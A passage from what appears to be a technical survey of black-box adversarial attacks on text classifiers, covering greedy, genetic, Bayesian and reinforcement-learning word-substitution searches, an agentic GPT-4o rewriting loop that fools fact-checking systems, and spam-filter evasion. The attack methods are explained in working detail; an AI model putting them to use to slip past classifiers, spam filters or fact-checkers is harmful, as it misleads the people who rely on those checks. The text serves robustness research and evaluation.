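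$$\tfrac13(0.02-0.04,\;0.15-0.04,\;-0.05-0.04)\approx(-0.007,\;0.037,\;-0.030).$$

A step of size 5 along this gradient changes the probabilities to about 0.32, 0.40 and 0.28. The words still change in jumps, but the attacker can shift the probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts. In practice, the attacker estimates the gradient from sampled substitutions. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses a policy with one set of probabilities for choosing which words to replace and another for choosing their substitutes.

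Continuous relaxations look similar but need more access. They let the input itself be a mixture, such as 70% "good" and 30% "fine", by averaging the two embeddings. Gumbel-softmax, a common version, gives substitute k the weight

$$y_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where π_k is its probability, g_k is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. At low temperatures, nearly all the weight goes to one substitute, which is k with probability π_k. The weights still change smoothly with π, so an attacker can adjust π by gradient descent.

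To do so, they need to know how the model's score changes with the weights, which is the target model's gradient. They can't easily estimate it from queries, because a service that accepts text can't accept 70% of a word. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, turn the discrete search into a continuous problem and solve it with gradients. An attacker who sees only scores would have to get those gradients from a surrogate model.

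### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Let f(S) be the largest fall in the margin that an attacker can get by editing only the positions in S. The function is monotone, meaning that it never decreases when S grows, because the attacker can always leave the extra positions alone. It is submodular if adding a position never helps more when S is larger:

$$f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T)\qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T,\; i\notin T.$$

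If f has both properties, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible fall. To see why, let OPT be the largest fall from m edits and g_k the fall after k greedy rounds. Adding all m positions of the best solution to the current choice would close the gap OPT − g_k. Submodularity means that their separate gains add up to at least this gap, so one of them must close at least 1/m of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, which gives

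$$\mathrm{OPT}-g_m\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^m\mathrm{OPT}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{e}.$$

An attack can still fail despite this guarantee. If the margin starts at 0.32 and the best set of edits lowers it by 0.40, greedy search might lower it by only 0.25 and leave the model's prediction correct. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker computes f exactly, which requires reconsidering the substitutes at every position already chosen. Most practical attacks keep each substitute once it is chosen, to save queries.

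Lei and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, the score for the attacker's target label is submodular in two simplified text classifiers.

The convolutional network has no dropout or final softmax. Its filters read non-overlapping groups of words, and each filter keeps only its highest response in the text. The weights on those responses must all be non-negative, and no allowed substitution may lower any filter's raw response. With 100 filters, a synonym equally likely to raise or lower each response would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of meeting this last condition.

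The theorem seems to need a further restriction. Suppose one filter gives 4 to a pair of words and 5 to another pair elsewhere, and replacing either word in the first pair adds 1. One replacement leaves the highest response at 5, but both raise it to 6. Each replacement raises the highest response only if the other has been made, so f isn't submodular, even though this network appears to meet all the stated conditions. The problem disappears if each word has one substitute and the attacker can change only one word in each group.

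The theorem covers a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries forward a single number as its memory. The weights on that memory and on the output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning it never gets steeper as its input grows. Sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs, and ReLU isn't concave. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

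### Two changes that work only together

It takes very little to break the greedy guarantee. Suppose an attacker may make two of three substitutions, A, B and C. Let a, b and c be 1 if the attacker makes the corresponding substitution and 0 otherwise, and let the margin be

$$0.20+0.05a+0.05b-0.05c-0.40\max(0,\;a+b-1).$$

The last term is an ordinary hidden unit that becomes active only if both A and B are present.

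| Substitutions | Margin | Best fall using these positions, f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 |
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A and B | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Edits A and B each raise the margin when made alone, but together they make the model err. A greedy attacker rejects both and chooses C, after which neither A nor B helps. The search ends with the margin at 0.15 and the model still correct. The margin has fallen by a sixth of the largest possible drop, and it would have fallen even less if C had a smaller effect.

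Testing every pair of substitutions would find the one that works, but the 85-code record has 357,000 pairs. A policy that samples several changes at once might also find it, which is a good argument for reinforcement learning. But a policy that started by changing five codes uniformly at random would draw that pair only about once in 36,000 samples. To do much better, the attacker needs some earlier hint about which codes matter.

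### How attackable are real categorical models?

Wang and colleagues extended the theory to classifiers that are not quite submodular. They use the submodularity ratio,

$$\gamma=\min_{S,A}\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\big[f(S\cup\{a\})-f(S)\big]}{f(S\cup A)-f(S)},$$

which compares the separate gains from several changes with their joint gain. The greedy guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ). A ratio of 1 gives the usual 63% and a ratio of 0.5 gives 39%. In the example with A and B, the separate gains are zero and the joint gain is 0.30, so γ = 0 and the guarantee disappears.

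Their main theorem gives a higher lower bound on γ when the classifier is smoother and closer to concave, so greedy search should work better against such classifiers. The bound is best treated as a rough guide because it adapts a result about choosing variables for a statistical model, where each chosen variable can take any value, while an attacker can only make a substitution or leave it out. If the product ab replaces the hidden unit in the example above, the function is perfectly smooth and the theorem gives a small positive bound, but γ is still zero.

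Wang and colleagues attacked a recurrent model that predicted heart failure, using 500 patient records. The attacker could add or remove any of 4,130 diagnosis codes in any visit, so a patient with 200 visits had 826,000 possible single changes. The results below are for the standard model, with each faster search considering four candidate changes per round.

| Search | Information used | Time limit | Success rate | Mean changes |
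|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | Scores | 3,600 seconds | 100% | 1.00 |
| Greedy search on random candidates | Scores | 60 seconds | 14% | 3.35 |
| Greedy search on candidates ranked by gradient | Scores and gradient | 60 seconds | 98% | 1.92 |

Every record had a single change that fooled the model, so the attacker didn't need to search the trillions of combinations. The hard part was finding that change, and the gradient made this far easier. On the intrusion records, which had far fewer possible changes, random candidates succeeded about 90% of the time.

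These results provide little evidence about realistic medical attacks, because Wang and colleagues did not check whether the altered records were plausible. Tighter validity constraints leave fewer changes to test, but they may also rule out the one change that would have worked. An attacker would then have to combine several weaker changes, and greedy search can fail to find a combination that works.

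Wang and colleagues also trained models with positive weights to make them submodular. As the theory predicts, the gradient-ranked search then needed fewer changes per patient record, an average of 1.44 instead of 1.92. The restriction lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on the patient records and by 7.3 points on the intrusion records. Developers therefore have little reason to build such models, which are easier to attack and may be less accurate.

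In the follow-up *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) use the gradient to shortlist positions and a bandit search to choose among them. They report that this took between a tenth and a third of the computation of competing methods. They also prove a bound on how far the search falls short of the best choices. However, standard bandit theory assumes that each position's rewards keep the same distribution, and here the distribution can shift as the attacker changes other positions. Bao and colleagues restart the search regularly and find that the rewards stay fairly stable between restarts, but acknowledge that they have no proof of this.

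A greedy guarantee can also help a defender. If greedy search lowers the margin by 0.10 and γ is at least 1, no attack within the same budget can lower it by more than 0.10/0.632, or about 0.16. An input with a margin of 0.32 is therefore safe within that budget. If the defender can show only that γ is at least 0.1, the limit rises to 1.05, which is too high to show that the input is safe. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues argue that greedy search can certify robustness for any classifier that meets a mild smoothness condition. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) later proposed measuring a model's sensitivity to each feature directly, which avoids the search, in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*.

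## How do score-guided attacks choose word substitutions?

A word-level attack has three parts: a set of possible substitutes for each word, constraints that the altered text must meet, and a search method for choosing which of the allowed texts to send to the target model. TextAttack, a Python library of text attacks, implements these parts as separate modules, so a researcher can replace one without changing the others.

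Most of the attacks below take their substitutes from one of three sources. WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning. HowNet describes words by their sememes, small units of meaning, so an attacker can look for words that share them. Counter-fitted embeddings are word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, and the attacker takes a word's nearest neighbours.

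### PWWS on a five-word sentence

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) is a greedy attack that measures two things about each word before replacing any. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Let P(x) be the score of the correct class for text x. The saliency score of word i is the fall in P when a marker for "unknown word" takes its place:

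$$S_i=P(x)-P(x\text{ with word } i \text{ unknown}).$$

The attacker also tests every substitute for word i and records the largest fall in P, written ΔP_i. The priority of the word combines the two:

$$H_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}\;\Delta P_i .$$

The attacker then goes through the words from the highest H to the lowest, replaces each with its best substitute, and stops when the predicted label changes.

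Suppose a model gives "Service was quick and friendly" a score of 0.90 for "positive". The scores below are invented.

| Word | Score with word unknown | Saliency | Scores with substitutes | Largest fall | Weight | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.88 | 0.02 | help 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.178 | 0.007 |
| was | 0.90 | 0 | none | – | 0.174 | – |
| quick | 0.70 | 0.20 | fast 0.85, speedy 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.213 | 0.060 |
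| and | 0.90 | 0 | none | – | 0.174 | – |
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.40 | affable 0.78, amicable 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.260 | 0.042 |

Filling in the table takes 11 queries: one for the original sentence, five for the saliency scores and five for the substitutes. The attacker replaces "quick" first, already knowing from the table that "speedy" lowers the score to 0.62. Adding "amicable" takes one more query. If the score is now 0.43, the model classifies the sentence as negative and the attack has succeeded after 12 queries.

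"Friendly" has twice the saliency of "quick" but still comes second. The saliency scores of two words can't differ by more than 1, because both come from subtracting a probability from the same number. Their weights therefore can't differ by more than a factor of e, or about 2.7. The falls in probability from the substitutions can differ by a much larger factor, so they mostly determine the order.

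An attacker who ranked the words by saliency alone would need 6 queries for the ranking, then 2 to test substitutes for "friendly" and 2 for "quick", or 10 in all. The difference is much larger on long texts. For a 300-word review with 10 substitutes per word, PWWS takes 3,301 queries before the first replacement. Ranking by saliency alone takes 301, plus 10 for each word the attacker tries to replace.

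On IMDB film reviews, PWWS cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words, or about 12 in an average review. When Ren and colleagues replaced words in reading order instead, accuracy still fell to 10%, but they had to replace 15% of the words. On these reviews, then, choosing a good order mainly reduces the number of changes needed. PWWS was less effective on Yahoo questions with ten possible topics, where it replaced 35% of the words and still left a recurrent network with 53% accuracy.

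PWWS can also replace a named entity with another of the same type, taken from texts of other classes. Ren and colleagues accept that this slightly changes the meaning, but the change is sometimes substantial. In one of their examples, the attack's only change to a hostile film review is to replace the rating "1/10" with "7". The rest of the review is still hostile, but the new rating could reasonably lower a model's confidence in the label.

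### Misspelling words and checking sentences

DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues (2018), also uses scores to rank words, but then misspells them. In an example from Ren and colleagues, "place" becomes "plcae" and "heart" becomes "herat". Readers easily correct these misspellings, but a model that looks up whole words may not recognise them. Ren and colleagues left DeepWordBug out of their comparison because a spelling checker can undo the attack. TextBugger, from Li and colleagues (2018), uses both misspellings and word replacements.

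TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, uses only real words. The attacker deletes each word in turn to rank the words, then tests counter-fitted neighbours as replacements, starting with the highest-ranked word. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers, and the attacker rejects any change that makes the lists too different. This check uses no queries because it runs on the attacker's own computer.

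### Keeping several versions of a text

None of these attacks revisits a word after replacing it, so they can miss changes that work only together. A genetic search is more likely to find them. Alzantot and colleagues published one for text in 2018. It works much like GenAttack, their attack on images, but combines two parent texts word by word to make a child, as *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) describes. The attacker then picks one of the child's words at random, tests all its substitutes and keeps the best.

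With the usual 60 versions, 20 generations and 10 substitutes per word, the attack could take 12,400 queries. Nearly all of them test substitutes for words chosen at random, whether or not those words affect the model's output.

Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang, Qi and colleagues applied to text in 2020, also keeps 60 versions. In its numerical form, each candidate moves towards the best point it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. Words can't move, so each version instead copies some words from its own best text so far and the best text overall. The attacker also scores every possible one-word change to each version, then draws one at random to apply. For a 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, this scoring takes about 12,000 queries per round.

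### Predicting which words matter

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, applied Bayesian optimisation to text. As in the image attack of Shukla and colleagues, the attacker uses a Gaussian process to choose what to test next, which requires a measure of how similar two texts are. For texts s and s′ with words w_i and w′_i, Lee and colleagues used

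$$k(s,s')=\sigma^2\prod_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathbf 1[w_i\neq w'_i]}{\beta_i}\Big),$$

where the indicator is 1 if the texts differ at position i and 0 if they don't. If β_i is 0.5, a different word at that position multiplies the similarity by 0.14. If β_i is 5, it multiplies it by 0.82. The attacker fits the β values to the scores seen so far, so a small β marks a position that strongly affects the model. PWWS and TextFooler rank the words once, on the original text, while this ranking changes as results come in.

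Long texts have too many positions to handle at once, so the attacker divides them into blocks. To choose where to start, the attacker queries the model once with each block deleted. Within a block, the attacker tests versions that differ by one word from the best text so far.

Once the model makes a mistake, the attacker keeps searching for a successful text with fewer changes. This further search can take most of the queries. Against BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier, the attack on short film reviews averaged 25 queries without the further search and 94 with it. An attacker who doesn't mind a few extra changes could skip it.

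Lee and colleagues ran their search with the same substitution set and query limit as each method they compared it with. The table shows their results on AG's News, a dataset of short news items on four topics, with BERT as the target model. The average query counts include failed attacks.

| Substitutes from | Rival search | Rival's success rate | Rival's mean queries | Bayesian success rate | Bayesian mean queries |
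|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | TextFooler | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 67.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 5,176 |

Bayesian optimisation did better in every row, and it needed about a thirteenth as many queries as particle swarm. It also works on sequences other than text. Lee and colleagues used it to replace amino acids in an attack on a model that classifies proteins as enzymes or non-enzymes. It succeeded on 99.8% of proteins with an average of 285 queries, compared with 83.8% and 619 queries for TextFooler's search.

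The success rate of the Bayesian search ranged from 70.8% to 96.0% on the same news items and model. Most of that difference probably comes from the substitutes and the rules for accepting them.

### Comparing searches on equal terms

By 2020, papers that proposed a new search method often changed the substitution set or the constraints as well, so it was unclear which change had helped. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) held those two parts constant and compared the search methods in attacks on BERT and an older recurrent network, using three datasets. The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no query limit. Each cell shows the success rate, then the mean number of queries on successful attacks.

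| Search | Counter-fitted embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3%, 259 | 58.2%, 395 | 95.1%, 1,300 |
| Full greedy search | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam search, 8 versions | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
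| Genetic search | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

Full greedy search tests every remaining one-word change after each replacement, so the number of model queries grows with the square of the text's length. Beam search does the same but keeps the best 8 versions at each step instead of one. If the attack ranks the words first, the number of queries grows only in proportion to length.

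Particle swarm had the highest success rate in these tests, but excluding one outlier, it needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search and succeeded only 1.2% more often. Genetic search did worse than beam search in nearly every test. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking the words when the text is long or time is short, and using beam search when the text is only a sentence or two.

PWWS looks less impressive here than in its original paper. It succeeded more often than ranking by deletion, but sometimes needed more queries than full greedy search. Some of its queries come from the implementation, which tests each word's substitutes again when it reaches that word instead of reusing its earlier choice.

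Even the simple ranking takes one query per word before the first replacement, so Yoo and colleagues found that random order did better at the smallest query limits.

In the table, the success rate varies more with the source of substitute words than with the search method. When words were ranked by deletion, switching from counter-fitted embeddings to HowNet raised the success rate by 58 percentage points. No change of search method in the table raised it by half as much.

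The source of the substitutes only partly explains the success rates. Counter-fitted embeddings gave the lowest rates in Yoo and colleagues' tests but the highest in Lee and colleagues' news test. TextFooler accepts a neighbour if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is at least 0.5, while Yoo and colleagues required 0.9. The datasets also differ, but the stricter threshold is probably the main reason for the reversal.

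### Why a looser substitution set raises success

Adding words to a substitution set never removes a successful attack, and it may add new ones. Suppose an attacker has 143 possible changes to a text, and each has an independent 2% chance of fooling the model. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁴³, or 94%. If a filter leaves only 50 of the changes, the chance drops to 64%, even though the search is equally good.

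The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses a language model to reject substitutes that don't fit their context, while PWWS doesn't. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that this filter removes 65% of the substitutes on average. Differences between the published results of the two attacks may therefore be partly due to their filters.

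When an attack sets loose limits on candidate substitutes, the extra words it allows are the most likely to change the text's meaning. Automatic evaluation still counts the attack as a success if one of these words changes the model's answer. Ren and colleagues found antonyms among the replacements made by Yang and colleagues' greedy attack, which did not restrict substitutes by meaning.

### Do people think the meaning survives?

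Ren and colleagues asked six paid workers to classify original and altered texts. The workers correctly classified 98% of the original film reviews and 93% of those altered to fool the convolutional network. This is good evidence that most reviews kept their overall sentiment, but a reader can recognize a positive review even if the meaning of several sentences has changed.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had people rate their agreement that the word substitutions preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

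In a grammar checker, half of TextFooler's texts and a third of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People shown a mix of real and altered sentences identified them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people, on average, roughly agreed that the substitutions preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The attack's success rate against BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on five datasets. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 93.2% to 5.3%.

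The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing that limit raised the success rate on Yelp to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%.

They also compared TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic attack's search under the same constraints, with BERT classifying short film reviews. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, which suggested that the greedy search was better. The next table shows the results of the comparison.

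| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's own | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Tightened | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Tightened | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search was slightly better under both sets of constraints, though it used at least 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent lead had come from looser constraints. Changing the constraints made a difference of more than 80 points here, compared with at most 4 for changing the search.

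The tightened attack's 11% success rate probably understates the share of these reviews that have a valid adversarial version, because its similarity threshold of 0.98 also rejects good paraphrases. The 91% rate is too high because it includes many failures counted as successes.

People find the task hard too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers and crowdworkers tried to fool a model by changing words in film reviews without changing the reviews' sentiment. Independent readers judged that only 58% of their texts that fooled the model still had the intended sentiment. Swapping single words may be a poor way to rephrase a sentence.

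### Letting a language model rewrite the sentence

An attacker can also have a language model rewrite the whole sentence, changing its structure as well as its words, and then use scores to choose among the rewrites. TREPAT, which Przybyła and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes this choice with a beam search. But many services return only an answer, without scores, and some allow few queries.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested rewriting with only a true-or-false reply and ten queries per text. Their targets were fact-checking systems, which search for evidence about a claim and then judge it. The attack repeats four steps:

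1. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rewrites the original claim.
2. Two similarity measures and a second call to GPT-4o check the meaning, and a smaller model checks the grammar.
3. The target judges the rewrite. If the rewrite passes every check and the target gets it wrong, the attack ends.
4. Otherwise, another copy of GPT-4o reads the earlier attempts and their results, and revises the instructions for the next rewrite.

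The published procedure queries the target even when a rewrite has failed the meaning check. An attacker could save queries by discarding those rewrites first.

The tests used 500 political claims. Three of the targets use recent language models: Verifact uses GPT-4o mini, ICL uses Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B, and Perplexity's Sonar uses its own model with live web search. ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words. The first column of results gives the best of four earlier attacks, including DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler.

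| Target | Best earlier attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Sonar | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The rates appear to count only claims that the target judged correctly before the attack. For example, Sonar judged 431 of the 500 claims correctly, and its 20.0% rate matches 86 of those 431.

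Rewriting clearly works against these systems, but the first column makes it look better than the evidence supports. The earlier attacks need scores, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a surrogate model and sent the results to the target. The rewriting attack could try ten texts on the target itself. With only a 2% chance of success per try, ten independent tries would succeed 18% of the time, a higher success rate than rewriting with fixed instructions had against Sonar.

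The version with fixed instructions also had direct access, so its results don't show the benefit of rewriting separately from the benefit of direct access, although Bethany and colleagues argue that they do. A fairer test would send ten different word-level changes to the target.

The earlier attacks were also limited to ten queries. If this limit applied to the surrogate, TextFooler could not even have finished ranking the words of a typical claim, which has about 17.

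The effect of revising the instructions is easier to assess, because the versions with and without revision had the same access and the same number of tries. Revision raised the success rate by 10 percentage points against ICL and by 4 to 5 points against Verifact and Sonar. This is a useful gain, though most of the successes came without revision. The whole attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim in GPT-4o fees.

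ClaimBuster's 97% should be read differently because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, so a rewrite succeeded if it only stopped the system from finding a match. That may be enough for someone who wants a false claim to escape notice, but it isn't the same as getting the system to call the claim true.

The successful rewrites may not have kept the original meaning. Three people rated 200 pairs of claims to set the similarity thresholds, but nobody checked the rewrites that fooled the targets. Those rewrites often contained "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A false claim that a senator took a bribe can become true if it is reworded to "the senator reportedly might have taken a bribe", so a fact-checker that accepts the new version may not have made a mistake.

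The success rates may also not hold for newer systems. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL both date from 2024, and Bethany and colleagues tested no later generation of either. An attacker could also use a newer model to write the claims, so the rates could rise or fall.

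## Does a learned policy choose word substitutions better?

PWWS, TextFooler and the genetic search each apply their own fixed rules to every sentence. Zang and colleagues argued that these fixed rules are why the attacks need so many queries. Their 2020 attack replaces the rules with a policy that REINFORCE adjusts after each failed attempt. They paired it with the substitution sets of three older attacks, so a better result can't come from allowing looser substitutions.

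### A policy for one sentence

For a sentence of m words, the policy has one list of probabilities for choosing which words to replace and, for each word, another list for choosing its substitute. Every word starts with a probability of 1/m, and if a word has n substitutes, each starts at 1/n. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Draw the words to replace, never the same word twice. In the experiments, the attack could replace up to 25% of a sentence.
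2. Draw one substitute for each of those words.
3. Make the replacements one at a time and query the target model after each. Stop if the model errs.
4. Otherwise, compute the rewards, update both sets of probabilities and start again from the original sentence.

If P is the score of the correct class, x the original sentence and x_t the sentence after t replacements, the reward and the return are

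$$r_t=P(x)-P(x_t),\qquad G_t=r_t+0.4\,r_{t+1}+0.4^2\,r_{t+2}+\dots$$

The attack draws all the words in a round before it receives any scores from that round, so the result of the first replacement can't affect the choice of the second until the next round.

### One update worked by hand

In an example with invented scores, a model gives the sentence "Quick, friendly service" a score of 0.90 for "positive". Each word has two substitutes, and the attacker may replace two words, which is more than the 25% limit would allow. In the first round, the attacker draws "quick" with the substitute "speedy", then "service" with the substitute "help".

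| Replacement | Score for "positive" | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick → speedy | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.346 |
| service → help | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The derivative of log p is 1/p, so for each choice the attacker made, the update adds the learning rate times the return, divided by the choice's old probability. Zang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.2 for words and 0.5 for substitutes. The word "quick" therefore gains 0.2 × 0.346 ÷ ⅓, or 0.208, and the substitute "speedy" gains 0.5 × 0.346 ÷ 0.5, or 0.346.

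The probabilities in each list now add up to more than 1. Zang and colleagues do not explain how they correct this, so the example divides each list by its total. It also leaves out the small effect of "quick" no longer being available for the second draw.

| Choice | Before | After the gain | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "quick" | 0.333 | 0.541 | 0.400 |
| Replace "friendly" | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.247 |
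| Replace "service" | 0.333 | 0.477 | 0.353 |
| Use "speedy" for "quick" | 0.500 | 0.846 | 0.629 |
| Use "help" for "service" | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.597 |

The policy correctly favours "speedy", but it has also become more likely to use "help", which made the attack slightly worse by raising the score from 0.65 to 0.66. This happens because the attack measures every reward from the original sentence, so "help" gets credit for the effect of "speedy". If the attack measured each reward from the previous step, "help" would get −0.01 and become less likely. Over many rounds the mistake would correct itself, because "help" would get little reward whenever it was used without "speedy", but most attacks don't last that long.

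### Results with the same substitution sets

Zang and colleagues attacked three language models that were close to the state of the art in 2020. ALBERT classified film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset), XLNet sorted news items (AG News), and RoBERTa judged whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They also attacked Microsoft's Azure text-analysis service with SST-2 sentences. They allowed up to 1,000 queries per text, or 300 on Azure, where each query took about a second and 100 queries cost about $0.20.

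The paper gives success rates only as graphs, and reports that the policy succeeded more often than competing methods against every target. The table shows the average number of queries.

| Substitutes from | Search | SST-2, ALBERT | AG News, XLNet | MNLI, RoBERTa | SST-2, Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Genetic | 366 | 640 | 228 | 28 |
| Word embeddings | Policy | 84 | 78 | 48 | 18 |
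| WordNet | PWWS | 101 | 173 | 86 | 100 |
| WordNet | Policy | 93 | 153 | 47 | 58 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 178 | 212 | 72 | 65 |
| HowNet | Policy | 81 | 93 | 39 | 54 |

The policy clearly beats the two searches that keep a population of texts. It used 77% to 88% fewer queries than the genetic search on the three language models. It used only about 10% fewer than PWWS, a greedy search, on ALBERT and XLNet, but over 40% fewer on the other two targets.

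PWWS is also a weak baseline for query counts. In Yoo and colleagues' WordNet tests, ranking words by deletion took 40% fewer queries and worked almost as well. With a similar saving here, the greedy search would need about 61 queries on ALBERT and 104 on XLNet, well below the policy's 93 and 153. This is a rough estimate, since Yoo and colleagues attacked a different model on longer texts, but a greedy search with a ranking like TextFooler's would have been a harder test for the policy.

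People judged the policy's altered sentences to be as valid as those from the other methods, as one would expect when all the methods use the same substitutes.

### Does the attack learn from past attacks?

Zang and colleagues say that their attack learns from its history and stores what it learns in its parameters. When scores are available, that history covers only one sentence and the policy's probabilities refer only to that sentence's words, so this is a per-input policy, like RIBA on images.

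The policy also has little time to learn within a sentence. A 20-word sentence allows five replacements, so each round takes five queries. Attacks on Azure with word embeddings average 18 queries. An attack of that length ends in its fourth round, and the first round is purely random. On ALBERT, 81 queries amount to about 16 rounds. If each word has ten substitutes, a 20-word sentence has 200 possible replacements, and 16 rounds can test at most 80 of them.

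Random sampling may therefore explain much of the success, at least on Azure, which misclassified 28% of the unaltered sentences and so was not a strong target. The comparison does not include a run of the same attack with both learning rates set to zero, which would settle the question.

Because the method changes several words at once, it could also find pairs of substitutions that work only when made together. Under the starting probabilities, though, it would try a particular pair only about once every 1,900 rounds for the 20-word sentence.

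Zang and colleagues describe a reusable policy for attacks in which the attacker receives only the target's predicted labels. A frozen BERT model encodes the sentence, and a small trainable network turns BERT's output into a probability of choosing each position for a substitution. The substitute probabilities depend only on the word being replaced, so they are the same for "quick" in every sentence. The attacker trains this policy on a surrogate model that returns scores, then uses it as the starting point for attacking the real target.

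During the label-only attack, each replacement that fails to fool the model gets a reward of −1, so the update can do little more than steer the policy away from choices it has already tried. With five replacements and the same discounting, the first gets a return of −1.65 and the last gets −1, even though there is no evidence that the first was worse. Most of what the policy has learned must therefore come from the surrogate.

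With word embeddings, this version averaged 70, 55 and 50 queries on the three language models, compared with 299, 557 and 163 for a genetic search adapted to labels. On MeaningCloud, a commercial sentiment service, it needed slightly more queries than the genetic search (34 against 29). The competing attacks had no surrogate to learn from, so the comparison favours the policy. A fairer comparison would use a competing attack that first ranks the words on the surrogate.

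Strangely, most of these average query counts are lower than those of the attacks with access to scores. Pre-training might explain this for the policy, but the genetic search, which had no pre-training, also used fewer queries without scores. The averages probably leave out failed attacks, which would make the weaker label-only attacks appear to need fewer queries than they do. If so, the first table probably understates the policy's lead over the population searches, since the policy succeeded more often.

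Zang and colleagues also tried starting the score-based attack from a pre-trained policy, but found the gain marginal compared with the extra time. Experience from other sentences therefore seems to add little to a fresh search when scores are available. The evidence that the attack learns from past sentences comes from the label-only setting, where the surrogate supplies the experience.

### Training a model to write the whole text

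An attacker can also train a text generator, which reads the original and writes a complete new version. The generator isn't restricted to a list of substitutes, but it normally receives a reward only after finishing the text, and early in training most of its texts receive almost none.

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a generator to rewrite spam emails so that a filter would accept them. The reward combined the filter's score for "not spam" with a measure of similarity to the original. In every experiment the generator collapsed within one to four passes through the data and produced strings of repeated, nearly meaningless words. Before that, it sometimes achieved a high score by listing words typical of genuine office email, regardless of the original message.

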